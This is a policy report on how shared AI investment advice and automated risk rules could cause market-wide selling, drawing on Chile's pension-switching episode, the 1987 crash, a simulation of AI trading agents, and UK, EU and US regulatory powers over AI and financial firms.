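Critics of bank regulation have long argued that common rules make banks behave alike. Their main example is value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. Kohli cites 2004 work by Danielsson and colleagues showing that prices become more volatile when all firms face the same value-at-risk limit.

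Suppose a rule meant to make banks safer limits each bank's value at risk, the daily loss it should exceed on only one day in 100, to $10 million. If prices typically move 1% a day, a bank can hold about $430 million of shares, because under the usual bell-curve assumption the one-in-100 loss is 2.33 times the typical move. If volatility doubles, the bank must sell half of its shares. One bank can do this easily, but 20 such banks would have to sell $4.3 billion at once, which would raise volatility again and force further sales.

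Rules for AI advice could have the same effect. If every product must pass one official test of good advice, developers will train their models to give the answers that pass. *Algorithmic Intermediation* warns that standards that make each institution easier to understand can also create the correlated errors that lead to herding. A diversity test carries a similar risk, because firms could make their products differ only on the official scenarios. Danielsson argues that a known and fairly fixed rulebook is an unusually good target for AI to optimise against, even when the AI stays within the law.

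This is a reason to design the rules carefully, but not to abandon them, since firms left to themselves also converge on the most accurate models. An authority could limit how much selling the combined advice may cause, let firms choose how to meet that limit, and vary the test scenarios. It should also accept different ways of showing that advice suits a client, because two sound advisers can disagree about whether to sell after a crash, and a test with only one right answer would penalise one of them.

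## Slowing the trades that follow the advice

Caps and diversity rules aim to change what AI models recommend. An authority could instead slow the trades that follow the advice. It could spread large orders over several days, make automatic selling rules less alike, or halt trading. In Kohli's simulation of AI-managed portfolios, all of these did far more to prevent market-wide selling than adding AI providers did. In Chile, however, limits on how fast savers could switch pension funds gave them a reason to hurry.

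### The firm that moved Chile's markets

Chilean workers pay 10% of their wages into private pension accounts. Since 2002 they have chosen among five funds, from Fund A, which holds the most shares, to Fund E, which holds almost nothing but Chilean bonds. In 2011 a firm called Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded") began telling savers when to switch funds, and at first it always moved them between A and E. Subscribers paid about $20 a year for the recommendations, which came with little explanation.

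In *Coordinated Noise Trading*, Da, Larrain and colleagues studied the first 15 recommendations. Once the firm became popular, a recommendation could move $1 billion to $5 billion, or 10–20% of the pension funds' assets. For a $2.5 billion switch, the funds had to buy or sell about $395 million of Chilean shares, almost twice what the whole market traded in a day.

Share prices moved about 1% in the direction of the advice on the first day and moved back within 15 trading days. The square-root rule used in the stress test gives a similar estimate, about 1.2% for an average switch of $2 billion, if Chilean shares typically moved 1% a day. Bond prices moved less, probably because Fund E held much more cash and could pay departing savers without selling as many bonds.

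The advice contained little information. It mostly followed the previous week's returns, so the market trend, rather than the savers' switching, may have moved prices. To check this, Da and colleagues built a statistical model of the firm's recommendations and applied it to 2003–2006, before the firm existed. They found no significant effect on prices on the 17 dates when, according to the model, such a firm would have recommended a switch.

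Most of the strong record the firm advertised came from one lucky call. An investor who followed every recommendation from July 2011 to March 2014 would have earned 26.5%, compared with 15.8% in Fund A and 21.0% in Fund E. An investor who started with the fifth recommendation, when the firm was first attracting attention, would have done worse than someone who stayed in either fund.

The share of savers who actively switched funds still rose from 6.3% in 2014 to 18.7% in 2018, according to *Effects of fund switches for Chilean pension members and their macroeconomic/financial impact*, Mosher and Antolin's 2020 report for Chile's Financial Stability Council. On some days, requests in the same direction reached 20% of a fund's value. Aldunate, Da and colleagues find in *Pension fund flows, exchange rates, and covered interest rate parity* that the switches also moved the exchange rate, because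 the funds hold many foreign investments.

Felices y Forrados sent everyone the same message. A chatbot adapts its answer to each client, which should reduce herding. But Chilean savers had to read the message and file a request themselves, whereas an AI agent with access to a client's account could act without the client doing either.

### Limits that made people hurry

Chile already had two limits on switching. A switch took effect four business days after the request, at prices from the second day, and no more than 5% of a fund's assets could move in one day. If requests exceeded that limit, the fund processed them in the order they arrived.

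Suppose savers ask to move 20% of Fund A out of shares. The fund needs four days to meet the requests, and its own selling lowers prices along the way, so savers at the back of the queue get less. A saver who expects a rush therefore has reason to apply at once, even without any opinion about the market. The published version of *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (Da, Larrain and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the trading restrictions had made the coordinated flows larger, because the queue had created the same incentive as a bank run.

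The four-day delay did not spread out the effect on prices either. Extra trading in the largest shares built up over about 11 days, but prices jumped on the first day. Da and colleagues suggest that other investors traded ahead of the pension funds, knowing what the funds would soon have to do, and that the funds themselves may have started early. The effect came mostly from recommendations to buy shares. These recommendations are easier to anticipate in Chile because short selling is limited.

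Regulators introduced the delay to catch clerical errors, not to calm markets, so its failure does not show that every delay would fail. But it does suggest that a large order should not be both slow and easy to predict.

The queue would be easier to fix. If savers ask in one day to move 20% of a fund and the daily limit is 5%, the fund could move a quarter of the amount each saver requested on each of four days. Savers would then gain nothing by applying earlier in the day. Some might ask to move more than they wanted, expecting to get only part of it, so the fund would have to hold them to the full request.

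Pension funds A and E adapted by holding more cash, and Fund A also replaced some Chilean shares with exchange-traded funds that were easier to sell. These changes made the next switch less disruptive, but savers decades from retirement gave up some of the higher return on assets that are slow to sell.

Other countries restrict how often savers can switch. Of the 30 jurisdictions that Mosher and Antolin compared, seven do so for moves between funds at the same provider. Colombia allows a switch every six months, Slovenia one a year, and Mexico one every three years. Mosher and Antolin also suggest allowing moves only to the next fund up or down in risk. They expect fees to be less effective, because overconfident investors assume they will earn the money back.

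A similar rule for AI could limit how far an app may change a client's share allocation in one month. Unlike Chile's queue, a limit on each account does not reward clients for acting before others. But it would delay some people with good reason to sell, so it would need exceptions for events such as job loss or retirement.

### What ended the switching

Chile eventually regulated the adviser. In January 2021 the head of the CMF, the country's financial markets regulator, told legislators that nobody supervised the suitability or knowledge of firms that gave mass pension advice (CMF, 2021). That April, the official gazette, Diario Oficial, published *Ley núm. 21.314*. The law covers advice that is not tailored to one person, including advice on switching funds, according to the law firm Carey's *Efectos en la regulación de pensiones de la Ley N° 21.314*. Advisers had to register and carry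 liability insurance. The CMF consulted on the insurance in *Comisión pone en consulta seguro para asesores financieros previsionales* (2021). These requirements led Felices y Forrados to close, according to the trade publication FundPro.

Savers' transfers fell 80%, from 8.2 million in 2021 to 1.6 million in 2022, according to CIEDESS's *Boletín de traspasos* (2023). The law does not explain the whole fall, because CIEDESS attributes the earlier peak to the pandemic and political uncertainty as well as to outside advisers.

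The transfer figures give some evidence that the law had an effect. Felices y Forrados recommended changes of fund, not of pension provider, and transfers within the same provider fell by 85%, while transfers to another provider fell by only 24%. But calmer markets would also have reduced changes of fund more than changes of provider.

On average, savers lost little by switching less. Fuentes Contreras, Hernández Fuentes and Salvo Cifuentes (2022), in *Evolución y desempeño individual de los cambios de fondos*, found that those who switched earned 10.1% less than they would have by staying in their original fund. Slower trading would cost clients more if the advice were better. Baldinger's clients, for example, used an AI assistant to move into more diversified portfolios, and a regulator would have little reason to delay those trades.

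Chile is now going further by replacing its five funds with funds organised by age from April 2027, according to Alessandri's *2026-2027 New Maximum TERs for Chilean Pension Fund Investments*. The system will assign savers to a fund automatically, as Subsecretaría de Previsión Social's *Minuta Reforma Previsional* explains. In *Transición a Fondos Generacionales*, Pérez, Moncado and colleagues (2026), economists at the bank BCI, expect this to end speculative switching. It would do so by removing most of savers' choice of fund, which a government can do with compulsory pensions but hardly with ordinary brokerage accounts.

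The adviser law would also be hard to apply to AI. Felices y Forrados only gave investment advice, so rules that it could not or would not meet ended the signal its followers shared. A general chatbot has many other uses, and regulators are unlikely to shut it down to stop people from selling shares.

### Selling by formula in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%, its largest fall in a single day. One cause was portfolio insurance, a formula that sells shares as prices fall so that a portfolio's value should never drop below a chosen floor. In a simple version,

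money in shares = *m* × (portfolio value − floor),

where *m* is a fixed multiplier greater than 1.

Suppose a portfolio is worth $100 million, the floor is $80 million and *m* is 3. The formula puts $60 million in shares and the rest in safe assets. If share prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $54 million and the portfolio is worth $94 million. The formula now puts only $42 million in shares, so the manager must sell $12 million of them.

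This works for one investor, because $12 million is easy to sell. Kohli cites estimates that investors held $60–90 billion of shares under such formulas in 1987. With the multiplier in this example, $60 billion of shares would produce $12 billion of sales after a 10% fall, and those sales would lower prices and trigger further sales. The economists Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland later argued that other investors could not tell this mechanical selling from selling prompted by bad news, so they held back when they might have bought.

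The risk overlays on AI-managed portfolios work in much the same way. Each protects its client, and each needs someone else to buy.

### Market-wide circuit breakers

A presidential task force on the 1987 crash recommended circuit breakers, and US exchanges introduced them in 1988. All trading in US shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Exchanges halted the market four times in March 2020, each time at 7%. Individual shares have separate price limits.

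A 15-minute trading halt gives people time to check whether the news is true, find cash and look for bargains. It would probably help most against a false story or a technical fault. It may help less when many investors rely on one model, because they could spend the halt asking it the same question. Kohli assumes that a client's daily chance of consulting an AI agent is 10% when the market has not moved and 55% after a move three times the usual size. On that assumption, a halt could come just as many clients are seeking the same advice.

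Existing circuit breakers would also fail to prevent most of the damage that AI advice is likely to cause. In the worked stress test, AI-driven sales lowered a calm market by about 1%, far short of the 7% threshold, even though clients with 30% of the advised money followed the advice. And a halt on share trading would leave savers free to ask for their money back from a fund while preventing the fund from selling shares to pay them.

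### A kill switch for AI trading

Breeden's idea of a switch that could limit or stop trading across the market made the headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden had in mind a meltdown caused by faulty AI models. She presented the switch as a question for the Bank's simulations and not as a plan, and did not say what would trigger it. There are at least four possibilities:

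| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The market falls by a set amount | Simple, and works whatever the cause | Acts late, and traders can see it coming |
| AI agents' net sales pass a set share of normal trading | Can act before prices have fallen far | Needs same-day data from every platform, and misses clients who place their own orders |
| An AI product's answers to test questions change sharply | Can catch a bad update before clients act | Cannot easily tell a fault from a sensible reaction to news |
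| An AI provider reports a fault or an attack | Identifies the model responsible | The provider may not know, or may delay |

The switch would also be limited to "faulty" models. An authority could justify using it on a model misled by a planted story, but not when a bank really has failed and every model correctly advises clients to sell its shares, even though the selling could be just as heavy.

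A switch that stopped only AI agents would leave other investors free to trade. Brokers would have to label orders from agents, and some clients would log in and sell by hand. The switch would also block purchases by agents. If agents had orders to sell $30 billion of shares and buy $10 billion, the authority would do better to limit their net sales than to stop every order.

Any halt that people can foresee may also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. If the market has fallen 6% and trading stops at 7%, an investor who needs cash has good reason to sell now. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. On two of the breaker's first four days, the market reopened after the pause, fell quickly to 7% and closed. Regulators then suspended the breaker. It is hard to know how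 much of the selling came from fear of the halt, but Chile's queue is separate evidence that people hurry when they might have to wait.

AI agents could worsen the rush to sell before a trading halt, since they can read the rules, monitor the threshold and act within seconds. Copies of one model may also all sell at the same distance from the threshold. An authority could reduce the rush by slowing trading gradually instead of stopping it, and by filling the same fraction of every seller's order. It could also keep the exact threshold secret, though traders would learn it after a few halts.

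### A simulated market with AI agents

Kohli tested several of these tools against each other, and against adding AI providers, in a simulation published in October 2026. Each simulated market contains 20 large US shares and about 3,000 clients, whose AI agents together manage 5% of the market. A simulated day goes as follows:

1. Share prices move by amounts taken from real trading days between 1990 and 2022. The simulation draws them in runs of about 20 days, so that calm and turbulent periods stay together.
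2. Each agent forms an opinion of the shares. Part of it is common to all AI providers, part belongs to the agent's own provider, and part reflects the client's circumstances. Agents also lean towards shares that have risen recently.
3. Some clients consult their agents, which then update those clients' target portfolios.
4. Automatic risk rules check every portfolio. Half of the clients have a rule that cuts their shareholdings when volatility rises, and 30% have one that halves them after a large loss.
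5. The agents place all the resulting orders the same day. The orders move prices by the square-root rule, and this pressure fades by 5% a day.

To measure the damage, Kohli calculates how far the agents' orders have pushed the market from where it would otherwise be, and how much that gap changes over each five-day period. The tail loss is the change that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. A tail loss of 141 basis points, for example, means that in one period out of 100 the agents' trading lowers the market by 1.41% or more. The measure excludes losses that would have happened without that trading.

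The tail loss rose from 62 basis points when agents managed 1% of the market to 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would see little sign of the larger tail losses.

Speed increased tail losses. Kohli compared the agents with a conventional automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client only about once a month. The agents' tail loss was roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

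### Which tools worked

Kohli ran each market twice, once with a tool and once without, keeping the clients, opinions and underlying price moves the same. The last column of the table shows how much the tool changed clients' yearly returns, adjusted for risk and trading costs.

| Tool | Change in tail loss | Change for clients (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% (±5) | +3 |
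| More personal advice | +3% (±3) | +16 |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) | +41 |
| Large random changes to each client's advice | +12% (±4) | −226 |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +40 |
| Orders spread over ten days | −36% (±10) | +54 |
| Order-flow breaker | −35% (±4) | 0 |
| Varied risk-overlay settings | −52% (±6) | −2 |
| Five-day orders, varied settings and breaker together | −63% (±4) | +36 |

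Spreading orders gives buyers time to arrive, but that explains only part of the benefit. If pressure fades by 5% a day, selling over five days reduces the peak effect by only about 10% compared with selling immediately, even if price impact is proportional to the order. The rest of the benefit probably comes from avoided trades. Clients turned over their portfolios about once a year in the ordinary version and 0.6 times a year with five-day orders, presumably because some orders became unnecessary before the agents finished them.

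A client could still lose by selling slowly. If prices fall 1% a day for other reasons, a client who sells $1,000 of shares in five equal daily parts gets about $20 less than one who sells at once. Clients would therefore prefer a platform without the delay, so the rule would have to apply to every platform.

**The order-flow breaker** limits the agents' net orders in a share to 10% of its normal daily volume once they pass 20%. Used alone, it was active on 15% of days, which is too often for an emergency measure. A tighter version cut the tail loss by 59% but was active on more than half of all days. Combined with the other two tools, the breaker was active on only 0.7% of days, because those tools usually kept net orders below the threshold.

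**Varied settings** had the largest effect of any single practical tool. Kohli gave clients different volatility targets, different thresholds for cutting losses, and risk models that used different lengths of historical data. Every client kept a risk limit, but the limits no longer all took effect on the same day.

The size of this benefit depends heavily on how similar the rules are to begin with. In the ordinary version, a client with 30% in shares has a volatility target of 6%, and one with 90% in shares has a target of 18%. But the second client's portfolio is also three times as volatile, so both rules start to sell when share-market volatility passes about 20%. If real platforms already use a variety of rules, making them vary more would achieve less than the 52% in the table. An authority could check how much the rules vary by asking platforms for their settings.

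The best tool also depends on the type of rule. When every client had a volatility rule, varied settings cut the tail loss by 65% and five-day orders cut it by 19%. All the volatility rules respond to the same market turbulence, and slower selling cannot change that. When every client had a loss rule, five-day orders cut the tail loss by 34%, while varied settings made no clear difference. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss on different days, but each then sells half of their shares at once.

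Kohli repeated the test of the combined tools under 14 other sets of assumptions, including different trading volumes and ways that orders move prices. The tail loss fell by 59–70% every time. The effect on clients was much less reliable, ranging from a loss of 103 basis points a year to a gain of 273, and none of the results was clearly different from zero.

### Why more providers made so little difference

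In the simulation, shared opinions mostly move money from one share to another. If a popular model recommends Apple over Microsoft, Apple's price rises and Microsoft's falls, but the overall market barely moves. Automatic risk rules, by contrast, reduce all of a client's shareholdings at once.

Kohli tested this by giving the agents stronger opinions. The largest moves in single shares, measured relative to the market, rose from 327 to 445 basis points, but the market-wide tail loss hardly changed. Among agents with strong opinions, making the advice more personal reduced these relative moves by 15%. This gives a regulator worried about crowding in single shares some reason to want more varied advice, though it does not help with market-wide selling here.

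Concentration matters much more when something goes wrong at one provider. Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days and measured how far the market fell as a result:

| Share of clients with the affected provider | Largest fall caused |
|---|---|
| 10% (one of ten equal providers) | 19 basis points |
| 40% | 67 basis points |
| 80% | 105 basis points |
| 100% (every provider affected) | 122 basis points |

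Dividing clients among ten equal providers did not help when all ten received the same false information. Even then, the combined trading tools reduced the fall from 122 to 64 basis points.

This experiment also shows the limits of Kohli's main conclusion about concentration. The pessimism was about the market in general, and the amount of market-wide selling depended heavily on how many clients shared it. In Chile, too, the advice was to move out of shares altogether, and one adviser was popular enough to move the entire market without any automatic risk rules. Having more providers may therefore make little difference when models give everyday opinions on single shares, but considerably more when they advise people to get out of the market. A stress test could measure how often real AI products give the second kind of advice.

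### Replaying the crash of 2020

Kohli also ran the agents through seven real periods of market stress. In the 2020 crash, the 20 shares fell 39.7% from their peak. With AI agents managing 10% of the market, the fall would have been 8.58 percentage points deeper, or about 48% in total. The combined tools reduced the extra fall to 2.52 points, though with a margin of error of 2.63 points.

The agents also deepened the 1998 and 2011 falls, by 253 and 178 basis points. But in the long decline of 2008, the market's lowest point was 148 basis points higher with the agents than without them. They sold early and bought again as volatility subsided, before the market reached that point. A tool for slowing trades would therefore be most useful in a fast crash.

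The figure for 2020 may be too high. Real prices in that crash already reflect selling by existing funds that cut their holdings when volatility rises. The replay adds the AI agents' sales to that selling, but AI-managed portfolios might partly replace those funds. The replay also leaves out investors who would have bought more because the agents' sales had made shares cheaper.

### An early warning from pooled trades

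A supervisor could not observe every client's opinions and risk rules, so Kohli designed a fragility index that needs only total AI-driven trading and public prices:

index = 10,000 × *Y* × *σ* × √*q* / (1 − *k*).

*Y* is how strongly orders move prices, *σ* is the market's daily volatility, and *q* is the typical size of the agents' daily net orders as a share of normal trading. As in the earlier fire-sale example, *k* is how much more selling each price fall causes. With *Y* at 1, volatility at 1.2%, *q* at 4% and *k* at 0.05, the index is about 25. The index doubles if volatility doubles or if net orders quadruple.

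In Kohli's test of warning signs across 240 simulated markets, the index explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses, compared with 23% for the AI agents' share of the market. Its typical error was still 39 basis points, against a median loss of 87. A supervisor could therefore use the index to detect a large rise in risk, but not to predict whether a loss would be 80 or 110 basis points. Leaving out *k*, the hardest part to estimate, made the predictions no worse, so a supervisor could start with the simpler version.

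To calculate *q*, platforms would have to combine their clients' trades, which they would not want to show to competitors. Kohli proposes secure aggregation, in which each platform hides its figure behind a random number and the random numbers cancel when someone adds up the reports. Suppose platform A's clients sell $30 million net, B's buy $10 million and C's sell $50 million. The platforms arrange to add 400, −150 and −250 to their figures, which sum to zero:

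| Platform | True figure ($ million) | Random number | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | +400 | 370 |
| B | +10 | −150 | −140 |
| C | −50 | −250 | −300 |
| Total | −70 | 0 | −70 |

The supervisor learns that clients sold $70 million in total, but not who sold what. Adding a small random error to the total prevents anyone from working out whether it includes a particular client's trades. Statisticians call this second protection differential privacy.

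The random error added for privacy matters only when there are few clients. With 10 million clients and a strict privacy setting, an order-flow breaker using the protected total worked as well as one using the exact figure. With 100,000 clients, the error made the breaker act on an extra 23% of days. The method assumes that platforms report honestly and do not conspire to uncover each other's figures. An intraday breaker would need new totals every few minutes, whereas Kohli's simulation works in whole days.

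### How far to trust the simulation

Kohli, an independent researcher, built the simulation alone and has released the code and results, but nobody appears to have reproduced it yet. It covers 20 large US stocks, which are among the easiest assets to sell. It leaves out corporate bonds and loans, where buyers can disappear and slower selling might matter more.

The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The similarity of their opinions is based on studies of real language models in other settings. Real models might change their approach in a crash, give vague answers or misread an unusual event. The share of the market that AI agents manage is also assumed, and it strongly affects the tail loss. The percentage changes in the table are more reliable than the losses themselves, because each compares two versions of the same market.

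For anyone designing a rule, the simulation's most serious gap is that nobody in it tries to get ahead of the tools. Agents do not sell early when a breaker is close to triggering, and no hedge fund trades ahead of orders it knows will take five days. In Chile, both investors and savers appear to have done this. The 24% reduction from slower orders and the 35% reduction from the breaker could therefore shrink considerably once people learn the rules.

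Varied risk settings should be less exposed to this problem, because no single threshold triggers the selling and nobody has to wait to sell. They also made almost no difference to clients' returns in the simulation. An authority could start by asking platforms to vary their settings, and require slower orders only for the largest automatic sales.

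## Who has the power to impose these tools

Financial regulators can impose many of these tools on the banks, brokers and wealth platforms they license. Regulators have much less power over companies that only supply the AI model, because most laws that cover suppliers deal with outages and cyberattacks. When a saver takes advice from a general chatbot, usually no financial regulator supervises it, though a regulated broker still handles the trade.

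### One recommendation, four routes

If a model responds to bad news by recommending that a saver sell half their holding in a named corporate bond fund and hold cash, the legal position depends on who delivers the advice and who places the trade.

| Route | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Unregulated, in the FCA's view | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Licensed adviser's product | Regulated by the FCA | Regulated by national authorities, which ESMA coordinates | Regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state |
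| Agent that a company runs, with discretion to trade | Regulated as investment management | Regulated as portfolio management | Regulated as investment advice |
| Agent that the saver runs | Only the broker is regulated | Only the broker is regulated | Only the broker is regulated |

**General-purpose chatbots** are the hardest case. The FCA considers them outside its remit, while tools built to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny.

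The wording of UK law gives the critics some support. A licensed firm generally gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation. The test for an unlicensed company is wider and covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Telling a user to "sell this fund" seems to meet that test. But the company must also be giving the advice "by way of business", and it is unclear how that applies to a chatbot people use mostly for other things.

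EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a particular financial instrument. A chatbot that takes account of a saver's age and savings before naming a fund may well provide one. US law covers anyone in the business of advising on securities for compensation, but excludes genuine publishers. In 1985 the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters that gave their readers the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that tailors its answers to each user is harder to describe as a publisher.

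An AI model's advice to "hold fewer bonds" names no particular investment, so it falls outside the UK and EU definitions of investment advice. The US definition is broader and can include advice on how much to hold in securities overall. This gap matters for herding because advice to leave a whole market can do more damage than opinions about single shares. Chile closed a similar gap by regulating advice that was not tailored to anyone.

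A licensed adviser remains responsible for what its product recommends, even if another company built the model. UK and EU rules require the advice to suit the client, and US advisers owe their clients duties of loyalty and care. These duties apply to one client at a time, so a firm can meet them with every client and still contribute to a sell-off.

A company whose agent trades at the company's discretion needs a licence in all three places. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what the regulator expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Its main concern is agents that start transactions, move money or make investment decisions at speed and scale, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026)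 reports that a company cannot avoid needing a licence by calling itself a technology provider. When a regulated firm uses agents, the obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

If a saver installs an AI agent on a home computer and gives it a brokerage password, the law treats the saver as simply trading. The broker is the only regulated company involved. Nearly every retail trade passes through a broker, so regulators can slow trades prompted by AI advice even where they cannot regulate the advice itself.

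### Where the UK boundary is heading

Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, recommended that the FCA review the effect of general-purpose models outside its boundary within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or do nothing. Mills also wrote that similar models could lead to "synchronised decision-making" in investment recommendations, and concluded that supervising firms one by one would not reveal it.

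The FCA seems to favour guidance. In October its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear" (Professional Adviser, *FCA*, 2026). She asked AI companies for clear and consistent disclaimers but set no deadline. Three days later another official, Sara Woodroffe, said the FCA would not advocate a change in the law (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). Members of the House of Lords had already pressed the regulator on whether to bring ChatGPT inside the boundary (Hughes, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, 2026).

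Disclaimers address a misunderstanding. EconoTimes reports that 44% of the younger people in one FCA survey wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. Some might check the advice more carefully if they knew it was not. But a disclaimer does not make the advice more varied, so those who act on the advice would still trade in the same direction.

A full licence might not help much either. It would give the FCA access to data and the power to make rules, but the main duty it imposes is to give each client suitable advice. Some providers might stop answering investment questions, leaving the rest with a larger share.

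Mills points to a less drastic option, the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring a full licence. The Treasury could, for instance, designate answering the public's investment questions above a certain scale, and the FCA could then require usage data and access for testing. The Treasury would need to make regulations, but Parliament might not need to pass a new act. Mills would also like the FCA to have such powers directly.

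### Laws that reach suppliers

**The UK critical third parties regime** lets the Treasury designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The process usually starts with a regulator's recommendation. The supplier then has three months to respond, and the Treasury has up to three more to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. Regulators can require a designated supplier to run scenario tests, report incidents, assess itself and submit to reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

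In April 2026 the Treasury declined to promise Parliament's Treasury Committee that it would designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year, saying only that it expected to make its first decisions in 2026. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of "apparent inertia" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

The Treasury has since designated nine companies. It designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July, then BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None is primarily an AI-model company. Google and Microsoft sell AI models, but oversight covers only specific services. The Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations and said that the government might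 later need to add AI firms (Lewis Silkin, 2026, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*).

**The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** has applied since January 2025. Under it, the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, designate critical technology suppliers, and one authority leads the oversight of each supplier. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The lead overseer can inspect a supplier and demand information, and can penalize the supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The overseer can recommend changes to the service but cannot order them. If the supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service.

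US law gives regulators two possible powers. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as though the bank performed them itself. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can also place a systemically important non-bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but only if the company earns at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities or holds at least 85% of its assets in them. An AI company with $50 billion of revenue would need $42.5 billion from finance to pass the revenue test.

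### Could these powers cover similar advice?

The UK and EU regimes could probably cover a faulty model, but not a sound model that gives many people the same advice. If a bad update made a designated company's model report defaults that had not happened, regulators could reasonably call that a disruption of the service. They could require the company to test for such errors, report them and be ready to restore the previous version. But if the model correctly reported a default and advised a million clients to sell, the service would have been working normally.

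BlackRock, a designated critical third party, supplies financial institutions with investment technology through its Aladdin platform. Investors who measure risk with the same software may cut their holdings at the same time, much as investors who share an AI model might. Designation gives regulators no obvious power over this similarity in behaviour. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* notes that oversight covers only the resilience of the services.

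UK regulators might argue for a broader reading of the law. Once the Treasury has designated a company, they can make rules about its services to pursue their own objectives, which include financial stability. On this reading, that power could allow a rule on testing for similar advice. The company would probably reply that Parliament tied the power to failure and disruption, so it cannot cover services that work properly. The company would also have a strong objection that the regime covers services to financial firms, not a chatbot's conversations with savers.

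DORA's wording leads to much the same result, because it focuses on how a supplier's large operational failure would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services. The US bank-services law is less tied to outages, so an examiner could ask whether a bank relied too heavily on one model. But it covers banks, not independent brokers or wealth apps, and the services it lists are mostly clerical, such as bookkeeping.

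Better incident reporting would leave the same gap. Rusu wants major incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near misses. If one model moved £5 billion out of bond funds in a day, that might count as neither, unless the rules defined such a movement as an incident.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to the problem because it regulates models directly. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, such as the number of its users.

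Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order measures to reduce risk, restrict the model's sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to companies outside the EU that offer their models there.

In the Act, "systemic risk" means a risk that comes from the most advanced AI capabilities and could spread widely, affecting the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Financial regulators use the term differently. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission has endorsed, singles out weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers that follow the code must also look for other risks, but they need not test whether clients would all sell the same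 fund.

The Commission could argue that herding fits the legal definition, since a popular model affects the market through its reach. The argument's weakest point is the link to advanced capabilities, because a mediocre model with 100 million users could cause more selling than a brilliant one with 10,000. Ross and colleagues' finding that more capable models trade more alike would help the Commission, but it comes from only seven models. The Commission would also need trading data and expertise from the ECB or ESMA to show that the advice could move prices.

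The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice, so the duties attached to that list do not cover investment advice either.

### Matching tools to authorities

| Tool | An authority could impose it today | It would need new law | Nobody could fully impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | From licensed firms: the FCA, EU national authorities, the SEC | Regular data on chatbot users' investment questions | Data on what people do after asking a foreign or home-run model |
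| Stress test | Of licensed products: the FCA. Of a model itself: the Commission, if it treats herding as a systemic risk | A UK or US right to a sealed copy of a public chatbot | A test that covers every privately run model |
| Concentration cap | On each licensed firm: the FCA | On one provider's share of all AI advice | On downloaded models that savers run themselves |
| Diversity rule | On each licensed firm, within limits: the FCA | Across firms or AI providers | Across countries |
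| Trading brake | On exchanges: exchanges and market regulators. On UK brokers' orders: the FCA | On chatbots' answers during a crisis | On all private bond deals |

The FCA can make rules for licensed firms to protect financial stability as well as consumers. It would have to consult and weigh costs against benefits, but it would not need a new act of Parliament to require varied risk settings or slower automatic orders. A bigger obstacle is that the FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing frameworks.

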